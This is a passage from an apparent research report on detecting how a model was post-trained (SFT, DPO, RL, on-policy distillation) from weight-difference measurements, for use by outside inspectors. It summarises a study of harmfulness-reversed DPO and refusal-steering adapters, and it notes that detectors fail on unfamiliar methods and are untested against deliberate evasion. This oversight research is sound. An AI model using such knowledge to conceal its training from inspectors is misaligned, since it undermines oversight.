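The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α is a constant. A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has about 9.4 million numbers, but at rank 8, A and B together have only 49,152. Developers often publish the trained A and B matrices on their own in a small file called an adapter. The inspector can get the weight difference from the adapter without subtracting one model's weights from another's.

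A matched comparison of SFT and RL exists for LoRA, but not yet for full-weight training. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with 1B to 7B parameters on mathematics problems in four ways. For each model and learning rate, they kept the questions, optimizer settings and batch size the same across the four.

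| Training | Answers | Influence of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference solutions | All equal |
| Rejection sampling | Written by a model before training | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Rejection sampling with a baseline | The same answers | Score minus the group average |
| GRPO | Written by the model during training | Score minus the group average |

They tracked the effective rank of the weight difference, which measures how evenly the change is spread over the routes that singular value decomposition finds:

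$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

where σᵢ is the strength of route i. Two equally strong routes give 2. If one of them accounts for 90% of the total, the result is about 1.4.

With GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. With SFT, it rose after about 25 steps at intermediate rates. Plain rejection sampling behaved like SFT, but subtracting the group average as a baseline, which gives wrong answers a negative influence, was enough to make it behave like GRPO. Whether the model wrote its answers before or during training made little difference.

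A label that groups rejection sampling with RL because both use scores would therefore combine two methods that look different in the weights. It would help to record separately whether training made wrong answers less likely. Effective rank is also less useful at the lowest learning rates, where developers usually run RL, because it fell under SFT too. GRPO's training paths did change direction faster at those rates, but Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing step 5 with later steps, which an inspector who has only the starting and final checkpoints can't do.

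### Six losses on the same answers

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) asked whether different training losses leave different traces when the data is the same. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics questions and used a program to mark the solutions right or wrong. They then trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six offline losses, which use a fixed set of answers. They later added GRPO in its usual online form for comparison.

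| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine similarity with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates all of them equally | 1 |
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights each answer by its reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Score minus group average, plus 0.1 | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token | 0.572 |
| DPO | Contrasts correct and wrong answers | about 0.06 |
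| Online GRPO | Scores answers the model writes during training | 0.025 |

RFT and RIFT changed the weights in almost the same direction as SFT, even though they use the rewards and people often describe such methods as offline RL. Nikolich and colleagues call most offline RL for reasoning "SFT in disguise" in their conference abstract. A classifier that relies on the direction of the update could not reliably separate the three methods, so it makes sense to give them one class, or to report the result as "SFT or a reward-weighted version of it".

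DPO looks easy to separate, but its learning rate was ten times lower than the other methods', and it was trained on about 1,800 answer pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the others. In a separate check, changing the learning rate tenfold reduced the similarity between two SFT updates to about 0.55. That is still far above the 0.06 for DPO, so the learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

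The random seed matters even more. Two SFT runs with different seeds had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, because LoRA starts from a random matrix A. A classifier given raw update directions might therefore identify the random initialisation instead of the training loss. Agreement across seeds was 0.99 for the strongest output pattern, but only 0.07 for the matching input pattern at the lowest learning rate. Features based on output patterns are therefore safer for LoRA adapters.

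Nikolich and colleagues conclude that online sampling moves the update away from SFT, whereas the four-way comparison suggests that subtracting the average does. The two analyses measured different properties, so both may be right. Nikolich and colleagues' offline GRPO also adds 0.1 to every answer's influence after the subtraction. When two of four answers are correct, the influences are +0.6 and −0.4 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, so the update keeps some of SFT's pull toward every answer in the dataset.

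### A simple model and its first test

Once the labels are settled, the researcher makes a table with one row per training stage and one column per measurement, all taken with the same test text, hardware and number format. A sensible first classifier is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{RL})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

where the xᵢ are the measurements, and the training program chooses the constants b and wᵢ to fit the labels. More flexible models have more ways to memorise a small dataset. Even logistic regression has plenty. With ten measurements, it can separate almost any eleven models perfectly, whatever labels someone assigns to them, so a perfect fit to the training examples means nothing.

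Paul (2026) built a classifier like this in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, a preregistered study of 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | SFT on preferred answers, with varied seeds |
| Reversed harmlessness | 8 | DPO trained to prefer the more harmful answer |
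| Reversed helpfulness | 6 | DPO trained to prefer the less helpful answer |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Activation differences written into the adapter, without training |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | The same procedure, kept for a final test |
| From an earlier trial | 4 | DPO |

Paul measured the change to the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, recording its size, how it was spread over routes, and how closely its strongest output patterns matched those of an average ordinary adapter. This gave several hundred features per adapter. He trained the classifier on a random 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest.

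The AUC was 1.00 for separating ordinary adapters from altered ones and for all six pairwise comparisons between the four main groups, so in each comparison every test adapter from one group scored above every test adapter from the other. In a separate analysis of the DPO adapters, the main axis of variation separated the two kinds of reversed preference and was unrelated to the length of training. The adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones.

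These scores are less impressive than they look because the comparison between the two DPO groups had only five test adapters. If those were split three and two, a random ranking would separate the groups perfectly one time in ten. Using only the query features gave an AUC of 0.50 with a confidence interval from 0 to 1, the full range of possible values.

The test adapters weren't independent of the training adapters either. All the adapters in the two DPO groups used the same seed, hyperparameters and 200 examples, and their training ranged from 50 to 2,000 steps. A 300-step adapter in the training set and a 600-step adapter in the test set may be little more than two checkpoints from one run. At eight examples per step, the longest runs repeated the 200 examples about 80 times, unlike normal post-training.

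The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the training method. The two DPO groups differ only in data, while the ordinary and DPO groups differ in method, data and choice of seeds. Paul didn't include a group trained with DPO on ordinary preferences, which could have shown whether the classifier recognised DPO or the reversed answers.

### Why the score inverted

When Paul trained the classifier to separate DPO adapters from ordinary ones and tested it on the steered adapters, the AUC fell to 0.00. Random guessing gives about 0.50, so the classifier ranked the adapters consistently but in the wrong order.

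Paul's explanation is that DPO builds up its change through many small updates spread across many directions, while steering writes a single direction into the adapter at once. If ordinary adapters have an effective rank around 4 and DPO adapters around 6, the classifier learns to score higher ranks as more suspicious, so a steered adapter with a rank of 1 scores as less suspicious than any ordinary adapter. Because the score is a weighted sum, it keeps falling as the rank drops further below those of the training examples, so the classifier can give its most confident scores to adapters unlike any in its training data.

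This can only be part of the explanation, because the classifier's largest coefficients were on the features for matches with the average ordinary adapter, and they were ten times those on the features for spread. Paul also describes the result as every steered adapter scoring below every DPO adapter. If the 0.00 comes from that comparison, it doesn't show whether the steered adapters also scored below the ordinary ones.

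The steered adapters were also broken. They made the model produce incoherent text at every strength, and a check with GPT-4o found none of 300 responses harmful, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on one working method will fail on another. But it does show that a classifier can score perfectly within its original groups and still fail completely outside them, which is a risk for an inspector when a developer has used an unfamiliar recipe.

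### Why random splits leak family identity

Paul's random split is the usual way to test a classifier, but it gives misleading results when many checkpoints come from a few sources. Schürholt and Borth showed that a program can easily recognise a checkpoint's source. They trained 250 copies of each of two small image classifiers, changing only the seed, and saved the weights after every pass through the data. A clustering program that used only the distances between checkpoints sorted them by run without a mistake, even after they compressed each checkpoint to 25 numbers.

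A random split might put step 400 of OLMo 2 1B's RLVR run in the test set and steps 380 and 420 in the training set. The classifier can then label step 400 correctly by copying the label of the nearest training checkpoint, without having learned anything about RL.

Pooling whole families causes the same problem. If a researcher combines Pythia's checkpoints with RL checkpoints from OLMo 2, a classifier that recognises Pythia will score almost perfectly on a random split and fail on a new base model. Using outputs instead of weights doesn't solve this, because outputs also reveal the family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 59.5% of 163 models to the right family with a simple comparison of their probabilities for single tokens, against 18.4% expected by chance.

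The researcher trains the classifier on all model families but one, tests it on the family left out, and repeats this for each family. Everything learned from the data, including the choice of features and the cut-off, has to come from the training families.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as one family. Tülu 3 8B and 70B, for example, share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so they should both go in the training set or both in the test set.

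Leaving out families usually lowers the score, sometimes to chance. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers, each on 25 of 50 object categories, and used a linear classifier to predict those categories from the weights. Accuracy was 84.4% when all the models started from one briefly pretrained network, but 50.2%, about chance, when each started from its own random initialization.

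Horwitz and colleagues found that adding training data from other model families lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on 350 models from one starting network was 84.4% accurate on that group. Its accuracy there fell to 68.6% when they added 700 models from two other starting networks, and was 72.4% after they added 350 more from a fourth. They used raw weights, which depend heavily on the starting network. Summary measurements such as leverage may carry over better, but that needs testing.

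### A trial on the released stages

No published study appears to have trained a classifier of post-training method on the released OLMo, Tülu or Pythia stages and tested it on a held-out family. The closest is Shiromani's survey, which measures the stages without training a classifier on them. Its leverage figures are enough for a small trial of such a classifier.

The task is to separate the survey's five DPO stages from its nine RL stages using a single cut-off on leverage. The cut-off is chosen using three of the four families and tested on the fourth, with each family held out in turn. It is the value that gives the fewest errors on the three families, set halfway between the leverages of the neighbouring stages. Where two cut-offs do equally well, the table gives both.

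| Held-out family | Cut-off from the other three | Correct stages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 1,037 | 8 of 9 |
| Tülu 3 | 1,235 or 2,406 | 2 of 2 |
| OLMo 2 | 2,406 | 1 of 2 |
| Zephyr | 1,235 or 2,406 | 0 of 1 |

In total, the classifier labels 11 of 14 stages correctly, compared with 12 for the best cut-off chosen after seeing all the stages and nine for labelling every stage RL. Only one of the four families has no errors. Eight of the 11 correct answers come from Olmo 3, so the total mostly reflects performance on that family. Holding out a whole developer isn't possible, because without Ai2's models the survey has only one stage left, Zephyr's DPO.

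### How many held-out families a low error rate requires

Even a perfect result on a few families says little about the error rate. Suppose a classifier makes a mistake on a new family with probability p. The chance that it makes none on n independent families is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

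| Independent families, no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five correct predictions out of five are therefore compatible with a classifier that is wrong almost half the time. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 5% requires testing 59 families with no errors, or 93 with one error.

The researcher needs to count false alarms and missed cases separately, because an inspector may tolerate one much more than the other. Showing that both rates are below 5% takes 59 families with a stage known not to be RL and 59 with a known RL stage. The same family can count toward both groups. The collection in *Coopshift* includes an RL stage for only three lineages, and even with a perfect score on those, the rate of missed cases could be as high as 63%.

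The calculation also assumes that the families are a random sample of the models an inspector will examine. Ai2's families share people, code and data, so counting them separately makes the limit look lower than it is.

### Manufactured runs

Since developers won't publish 59 suitable families soon, researchers can create labelled examples by training models themselves. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to a related problem, estimating what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several categories, such as news topics.

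WARP takes the base model, the fine-tuned model and some sample texts from each category. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. For each intermediate model, it computes how a training step on each sample text would change the weights, and how far that change points toward the fine-tuned model. If the changes from sports articles point strongly in that direction, the training data probably included many sports articles. Averaging over the texts in each category gives a table with one row per category and one column per intermediate model.

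A small neural network then converts the table into estimated shares. To train and test the network, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. For each dataset and model, they repeatedly trained the network on 32 of the 40 fine-tuning runs and tested it on the other eight.

| Method | Average error, BERT | Average error, GPT-2 |
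|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Checking which sample texts became more probable | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP without manufactured runs | 8.6 points | 12.7 points |
| WARP with manufactured runs | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

The errors are in percentage points. For both versions of WARP, the table gives the result for the better of two similar ways of blending the weights. The manufactured runs helped. On BERT, WARP without them did worse than the simpler check on sample texts. These runs can be short because nobody needs to use the resulting models.

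Every test model had the same base, data source and procedure as the training runs, so the results don't show whether the network would work on a different base model. Huang and colleagues leave multi-stage training to future work.

A researcher could produce runs for post-training methods in the same way. Two methods, five datasets, four learning rates and three seeds would give 120 runs from one base model. Varying the learning rate independently of the method, and using the same precision throughout, would stop the classifier from mistaking a difference in learning rate or precision for a difference in method. Ready-made runs often lack these controls. For example, Zhang and colleagues used the usual learning rate for each method.

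The 120 runs would still count as one family in the table above. They would be most useful if the inspector knows the target's starting checkpoint and can train all 120 from it. The result of Horwitz and colleagues suggests that this is the easiest case. The classifier then has to work on new recipes but not on new base models, so the test should hold out whole datasets and training programs. With five datasets, a perfect result is again consistent with a true error rate of up to 45%.

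Researchers can include every post-training stage in runs they train themselves, as Banaei and colleagues did when they reran OLMo 2 1B. Still, rerunning a recipe on another base model doesn't quite reproduce the developer's procedure. Ai2 built the DPO data for OLMo 2 1B partly from its own SFT model's answers. Chang and colleagues kept the same preference pairs when they applied the recipe to other base models, so those models learned from answers that another model had written.

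Runs with default settings can differ even more from released checkpoints. Shiromani's plain DPO runs had about a fifth of the leverage of Ai2's release, so a classifier trained only on plain runs might not recognise the released DPO stage. Manufactured runs also leave out whatever the researcher didn't think of, such as an unpublished algorithm, an unusual merge or a deliberate attempt to hide RL, and adding more seeds doesn't introduce new settings or methods.

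### Setting the cut-off and allowing "undetermined"

Logistic regression gives a number between 0 and 1, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for assigning a label. The natural choice of 0.5 is suitable when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. An inspector who might accuse a developer of a false declaration will want a higher cut-off.

One option is to set the cut-off just above the highest score among the held-out families without RL. With 19 such families, the chance of flagging another family without RL is at most 5%, by the ranking argument that Chen and colleagues use for reruns. This chance is an average over all the sets of 19 that the researcher might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a cut-off that flags far more. The researcher needs 59 families, as before, to be 95% confident that this particular cut-off flags at most 5% of families without RL.

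Adding a second, lower cut-off for "no RL" creates a range between the two cut-offs where the classifier outputs "undetermined". In Shiromani's survey, DPO and RL overlap for leverages from 378 to 1,508. A classifier that labelled only stages outside that range would correctly label three of the 14, all DPO. It would never identify RL, since all nine RL stages fall inside the range. Leverage alone therefore can't support a cautious classification of a stage as RL rather than DPO, although the single cut-off seemed to work fairly well.

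The classifier should also return "undetermined" when a target lies outside the range of its training examples, even if the score is close to 0 or 1. This rule might have flagged Paul's steered adapters, whose changes were concentrated in essentially one direction. A doubtful starting checkpoint or an unknown number format is also a reason to withhold a verdict.

Reports should give the share of undetermined cases alongside the error rates, because a classifier can avoid nearly all errors by rarely answering. For each kind of error, they should state the number of held-out families, the number of mistakes and the highest plausible error rate. They should also list the mistakes by family, because "11 of 14 correct" in the trial above would not show that the cut-off failed on the only family from outside Ai2.

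## Whether results from small open models carry over to frontier systems

Every model in Shiromani's survey has 8 billion weights or fewer and is dense rather than a mixture of experts. Frontier systems are probably much larger. Their developers also tend to use more RL, and some have replaced the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR with something else. Any of these differences could push a measurement past a cut-off that works on Olmo 3 7B.

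### Size

The best evidence on size comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Shiromani trained with the same SFT and DPO recipes. At the same displacement, SFT had 4 to 6 times as much leverage in the 7B model as in the 0.5B model, and DPO had 1.1 to 2.7 times as much. Leverage fell in both models as training moved the weights further, so that pattern carried over to the larger model even though the leverage values didn't.

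That difference is large enough to make a fixed threshold fail. At a displacement of 0.0005, SFT on the 7B model had a leverage of 804, which implies roughly 130 to 200 for the 0.5B model. An inspector who had calibrated on the small model might reasonably treat a leverage above 250 at this displacement as evidence against SFT, but the 7B SFT run had about three times that leverage.

The ranking of the two methods also changed. At 0.5B, DPO had more leverage than SFT even at a displacement of about 0.0003. At 7B, DPO had less leverage than SFT at a displacement of 0.0005 (647 against 804) but more at 0.003 (227 against 79). Shiromani ran each 7B setting only once, but repeats of the same recipes at 0.5B differed by at most 9%, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

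If SFT's leverage kept growing with size at the same rate, a model 100 times larger than the 7B model would have 11 to 23 times the 7B model's leverage at the same displacement. Two sizes from one model series are far too few to establish such a trend. But an inspector who applies a small-model threshold to a frontier system assumes that leverage doesn't change with size, and these two sizes suggest that it does.

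Update sparsity carries over better. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tülu 3 70B, while SFT left 15% or less unchanged in both. In this family, the gap between SFT and DPO was wider in the larger model, so a cut-off that separated them at 8B would also have worked at 70B. Size may not be the only reason for the wider gap, because Ai2's recipe sets a lower DPO learning rate at 70B than at 8B. However, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* lists the same rate for both.

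### Mixtures of experts

*SparseRL-Sync* provides most of the evidence on mixture-of-experts models. It tracked weight changes during RL in a dense model with 8 billion weights and in mixture-of-experts models with 30, 106 and 671 billion. In all four, at least 98% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one update to the next. The figure reached 99.5% in the largest model within a few updates but was only 98% to 99% in the 106-billion model, so the sparsity of updates didn't rise steadily with model size.

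RL on mathematics changed almost every expert tensor in the 30-billion-parameter model, even though each token uses only a few experts. Over ten consecutive updates, 98% of these tensors changed every time, and only 14 (0.46%) never changed. An inspector therefore can't identify RL by looking for untouched experts, and has to count individual weights, as in a dense model.

These counts are good evidence that rounding hides small steps in much the same way at every model size. But they describe single updates, and *SparseRL-Sync* didn't measure SFT, so they don't establish that SFT and RL remain distinguishable in a mixture of experts.

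Leverage is harder to measure in these models. It relies on a linear approximation of how the logits change, but in a mixture of experts, a small weight change can also send a token to different experts, and the logits may then jump. The usual derivative misses this jump because it treats the choice of experts as fixed. Researchers could check how much this matters by applying a fraction of the weight change and measuring the KL divergence directly. Shiromani did this on small dense models, and the direct measurement agreed with the approximation to within 4% in 649 of 659 checks.

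### Longer reinforcement learning

Even the extended RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had only 2,300 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 8,000, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. Steps are a poor unit for comparing training runs, because one step can cover a hundred attempts or several thousand, but developers rarely publish anything better. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that post-training reports often omit the details another team would need to repeat the work.

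Models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B show what more RL might do to the measurements. DeepScaleR moved the weights by 0.0008 in Shiromani's measurements, and NVIDIA's ProRL, a much longer run, moved them by 0.0032. A third RL model, JustRL, moved them even further. The table's value for DeepScaleR is slightly lower because the table uses figures from *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, which rounded all the weights to bfloat16 before subtracting them.

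| Training from the DeepSeek checkpoint | Relative displacement | Weights unchanged | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.0007 | 78% | 16 |
| RL (JustRL) | 0.0050 | 35% | 12 |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.0083 | 27% | 46 |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.0072 | 29% | 28 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.0005 | 83% | 9 |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.0012 | 70% | 7 |

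JustRL moved the weights about 70% as far as the SFT run on its own answers did, and left only slightly more of them unchanged. An inspector who had calibrated on Olmo 3, where SFT moved the weights a hundred times as far as RL, would mistake JustRL for an SFT model. The learning rate may explain this as much as the length of the run does. Either way, a developer who trains hard enough with RL can move the weights further than RL did in the small families.

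The gap between how far SFT and RL move the weights is also wider in Olmo 3 than in some other families. SFT moved Tülu 3 8B by 0.026, compared with 0.15 or more in Olmo 3. The GRPO stage of Tülu 3.1 moved the same model by 0.0020, so SFT moved the weights only 13 times as far as RL. GRPO moved them nearly three times as far as the original PPO stage, which started from the same DPO checkpoint.

Stable rank, the last column of the table, separates JustRL from SFT better. Like effective rank, it measures how many directions carry the weight change:

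$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where the σᵢ are again the strengths of the routes in the weight difference, and σ₁ is the strongest. The table reports the median over a model's weight matrices.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports stable ranks for 13 pairs of checkpoints. They ranged from 7 to 20 in the ten pairs where the model learned from its own answers, and from 28 to 83 in the three where it was trained on fixed answers, so any cut-off between 21 and 27 would classify all 13 correctly. This result is promising, and it covers two models that read images as well as text. But the three examples of training on fixed answers all come from closely related models, and the two SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the matching distillation runs.

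Stable rank also changes during training. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked it in Qwen3 models and found that it rose under SFT and fell under RLVR. Stable rank could therefore be low after a short SFT run and high after a short RL run. If these trends continue, they should widen the gap between SFT and RL in long runs, which are the ones that matter at the frontier.

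### Reinforcement learning with tools

Many developers now also train models as agents. The model runs a command or a search, reads the result, and decides what to do next, sometimes for dozens of steps before a program scores the outcome. The RL stages in Ai2's families mostly score a single answer, so they are of little use for calibrating a test for agent training.

Rufus-Air is the best-documented example with a public starting checkpoint. A team at Amazon started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture of experts with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. They trained it in eight stages, each starting from the result of the previous one:

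1. SFT
2. RL on reasoning
3. RL on coding
4. RL on following instructions
5. Training as a general agent that uses tools
6. Training as a coding agent
7. Training as a search agent
8. RL from human-style preferences

A researcher with the checkpoint from each stage could compare RL with and without tools within a single model, which no Ai2 family allows. However, the comparison would not isolate the effect of tools. Chang and colleagues deliberately put the rewards that are hardest to cheat first, so the agent stages come later and differ from the reasoning stage in their rewards as well as their use of tools.

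The "SFT" label needs the same care here as in Olmo 3. Rufus-Air's SFT used 9 million examples, and nearly 46% of them show a model working as an agent. Some of the source datasets contain answers or whole sessions from DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and other RL-trained models. A test for the habits of an RL-trained agent could easily flag the SFT checkpoint, even though RL had not yet begun.

*SparseRL-Sync* has the only direct comparison of weight changes between agentic RL and other kinds. In its 30-billion-parameter model, each update of an agentic RL run changed 0.70% of the stored values, compared with 0.60% to 0.61% for four other kinds of RL. By this measure, tools make very little difference. But the changes may add up differently over a whole run, and the sparsity of one update doesn't measure leverage or changed predictions. Both also depend on the test text. Web pages and mathematics problems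 might miss what an agent learned about using a command line, so the inspector would need to include transcripts of tool use.

TCOD-B2F, a smaller public agent, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated household tasks. The training used on-policy distillation, so the agent can't serve as an example of agentic RL, although its weight difference looks like that of an RL stage, with a displacement of 0.0006 and 81% of the weights unchanged.

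### Specialists recombined into one model

On-policy distillation is the larger problem for tests built on the open families, because in 2026 several developers made it the last main stage of post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, released in January. Xiaomi trained about six specialist models, each with SFT and then RL on one subject, and then trained a single student to match all of them. DeepSeek and NVIDIA used the same method with more than ten teachers for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and NVIDIA ran the process twice.

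Lambert and Timbers give practical reasons for the change. When developers mix RL on mathematics, code and tool use in one run, improving the model in one subject eventually makes it worse in another. Separate teams can also train specialists in parallel, which suits a large company.

In the combining stage, the student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject gives its own probability for every token the student wrote. Averaged over the student's answers, training reduces

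$$\sum_t\big[\log\pi(y_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t)\big]$$

where π(y_t) is the student's probability for token t, given the text before it, and π_T(y_t) is the teacher's. Suppose the student gave a token 50%. If the teacher gave it 10%, the term is log 5, or about 1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gave it 90%, the term is about −0.6, and training makes it more likely.

This distillation stage combines the model's own answers with a signal at every token, so none of the labels SFT, DPO and RLVR describes it. Shen and colleagues compared distillation with SFT and RLVR on Qwen3-8B. They started distillation and RLVR from the same SFT checkpoint, with mathematics questions from the same source, and measured SFT from the base model.

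| Measurement | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the main directions in a typical layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Relative change in the strengths of a matrix | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |
| Changes that fall on the smallest 30% of weights | 32% | 54% | 73% |

Update sparsity can't distinguish distillation from RL, at least across different models, so adding a third class with two cut-offs wouldn't be enough. On Qwen3-8B, distillation is in between on every measure and leaves fewer weights unchanged than RL. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, distillation also left fewer weights unchanged than RL in a comparison on a model that reads images, but more in both comparisons from the DeepSeek checkpoint.

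A classifier trained without examples of on-policy distillation will mislabel it, most likely as RL. The earlier study of 38 adapters showed that a classifier can fail completely on an unfamiliar method. Researchers could train their own distilled models as examples, and Instella-MoE's last stage gives them one release to test on, although it mixes distillation with RL.

MiniCPM5-1B is another, and its developer has also published the SFT checkpoint. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, the weights have a displacement of 0.0007 and 82% of them are unchanged, which is well within the range for RL. The developer says the recipe combines RL and on-policy distillation, so we can't use this pair to separate their effects either.

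The more serious difficulty for an inspector is that much of the RL now happens in models that the developer never releases. Subtracting the student's starting checkpoint from the final model gives only the change made by distillation, not the specialists' own training. In the JustRL rows of the table above, the teacher's RL moved the weights by 0.0050 and left 35% of them unchanged, while distilling from that teacher moved the student's weights by only 0.0012 and left 70% unchanged. An inspector who had only the student could not tell how much RL the teacher had been through.

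The positions of the changed weights don't identify the teacher either. DeepScaleR and the student distilled from it share about three times as many changed weights as chance would predict, but two students with different teachers also share 2.6 times as many. As with RL and DPO, the overlap seems to come mostly from the starting checkpoint.

Not every developer uses this method. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5, whose developers used SFT followed by joint RL on text and images. MAI-Thinking-1 combines three RL specialists through ordinary SFT on their answers, followed by another round of RL, much as DeepSeek V3.2 did with six. An inspector therefore can't assume any one training sequence for a frontier system, so the test should also try to identify the sequence.

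### Large open-weight pairs

A few large models with public starting checkpoints fall between the small families and closed frontier systems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most useful for studying RL because its developers applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL.

This is encouraging for a sparsity test. A cut-off of 60%, which would have worked on the study's smaller models, also works on a model almost a hundred times larger, after a long run. Longer RL left fewer weights unchanged on the small DeepSeek models, so the share might have been much lower here. DeepSeek has since reported in *Nature* that the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶. This is higher than for the other models in the study that learned from their own scored answers, so an unusually low rate doesn't explain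 the high share of unchanged weights.

The measurement has other weaknesses. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored changes of up to 0.00001, so the share of exactly equal weights may be lower than reported. They describe all their models as bfloat16, but if the DeepSeek files were converted from a coarser 8-bit format, the conversion alone would have hidden some changes. Their study also has no SFT model from the same base, so we don't know whether SFT at this size would fall below the cut-off.

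The official GLM-4.5-Air, INTELLECT-3 and Rufus-Air are finished assistants that were all trained from GLM-4.5-Air-Base. They share a size, an architecture and a starting point, so differences between their weight changes must come from post-training or from how the developers stored the results. Each model combines several training stages, so these comparisons are better for testing whether a measurement gives stable results across developers than for telling SFT from RL. *SparseRL-Sync* also used this base for its 106-billion-parameter RL measurements.

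The Tülu 3 models at 70B and 405B are dense and use a familiar recipe, which makes them less like a frontier system but also the cleanest test of how size affects results, although some learning rates differ between sizes. Ai2 has published the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at both sizes, but Shiromani's survey covers only the 8B version.

### What outsiders can obtain

Many frontier developers publish no weights, which rules out every measurement based on weight differences, activations or stable rank. Some interfaces return a few token probabilities, enough for a test like Self-Critique, but that test checks whether a model practiced on particular problems and doesn't establish the training method. For these systems, results from the released families are useful only if someone inside the company can run the relevant tests.

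When a developer publishes the final weights without the base model, an inspector can try related public models as the starting point. A poor guess is easy to notice because the weights will differ far too much. An earlier version of the same base model, or the base before a last round of mid-training, is a more dangerous guess because it could look right while the measured difference includes changes that post-training didn't make.

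Compression makes checkpoints harder to compare, even when both are public. Developers often release large models in 8-bit or smaller formats, which discard small weight changes. Shiromani simulated this loss by deleting the smallest changes from several released weight differences and remeasuring leverage. In the table, a step is the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, and the percentages give the share of weights left unchanged.

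| Changes deleted | Tülu 3 8B DPO | Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO | Tülu 3 8B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,570 (76%) | 6,165 (67%) | 621 (79%) |
| Smaller than 2 steps | 20,386 (92%) | 6,770 (86%) | 326 (93%) |
| Smaller than 4 steps | 13,084 (96%) | 5,675 (93%) | 182 (97%) |

The DPO stages kept most of their leverage, but the RLVR stage lost almost half at the first cut and 70% at the second. A test for DPO might therefore still work after compression, while RL might look more like SFT. Real compression also adds rounding errors to the weights that training didn't change, so its effect could be worse.

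A release in a finer format causes the opposite error. DeepScaleR's developers published it in 32-bit format. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* rounded it to bfloat16 and found that 77.4% of its weights exactly matched their starting values. Zhu and colleagues had reported 53.8% for the same model, counting weights as unchanged if they differed by no more than 0.1%. That tolerance is finer than bfloat16 can represent, so they probably counted many weights as changed that would look unchanged in bfloat16. The storage format alone can move a model across a cut-off.

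Honest releases cannot test the harder case of a developer trying to mislead an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes a similar gap for classifiers that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. These classifiers reach 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

### What is likely to carry over

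The case for transfer is that developers of large and small models mostly use the same kind of optimizer, similar objectives and the same number formats. Rounding should therefore hide small weight updates in both, as the *SparseRL-Sync* measurements suggest.

Some rankings of training methods also repeat across models. DPO had more leverage than the RLVR stage after it in all four Ai2 lines that Shiromani measured. RL and preference training left more weights unchanged than SFT did in Tülu 3 at both 8B and 70B, in Qwen3-8B and in the models descended from the DeepSeek checkpoint, although JustRL was nearly an exception. Rankings specific to one recipe would be unlikely to hold across so many base models.

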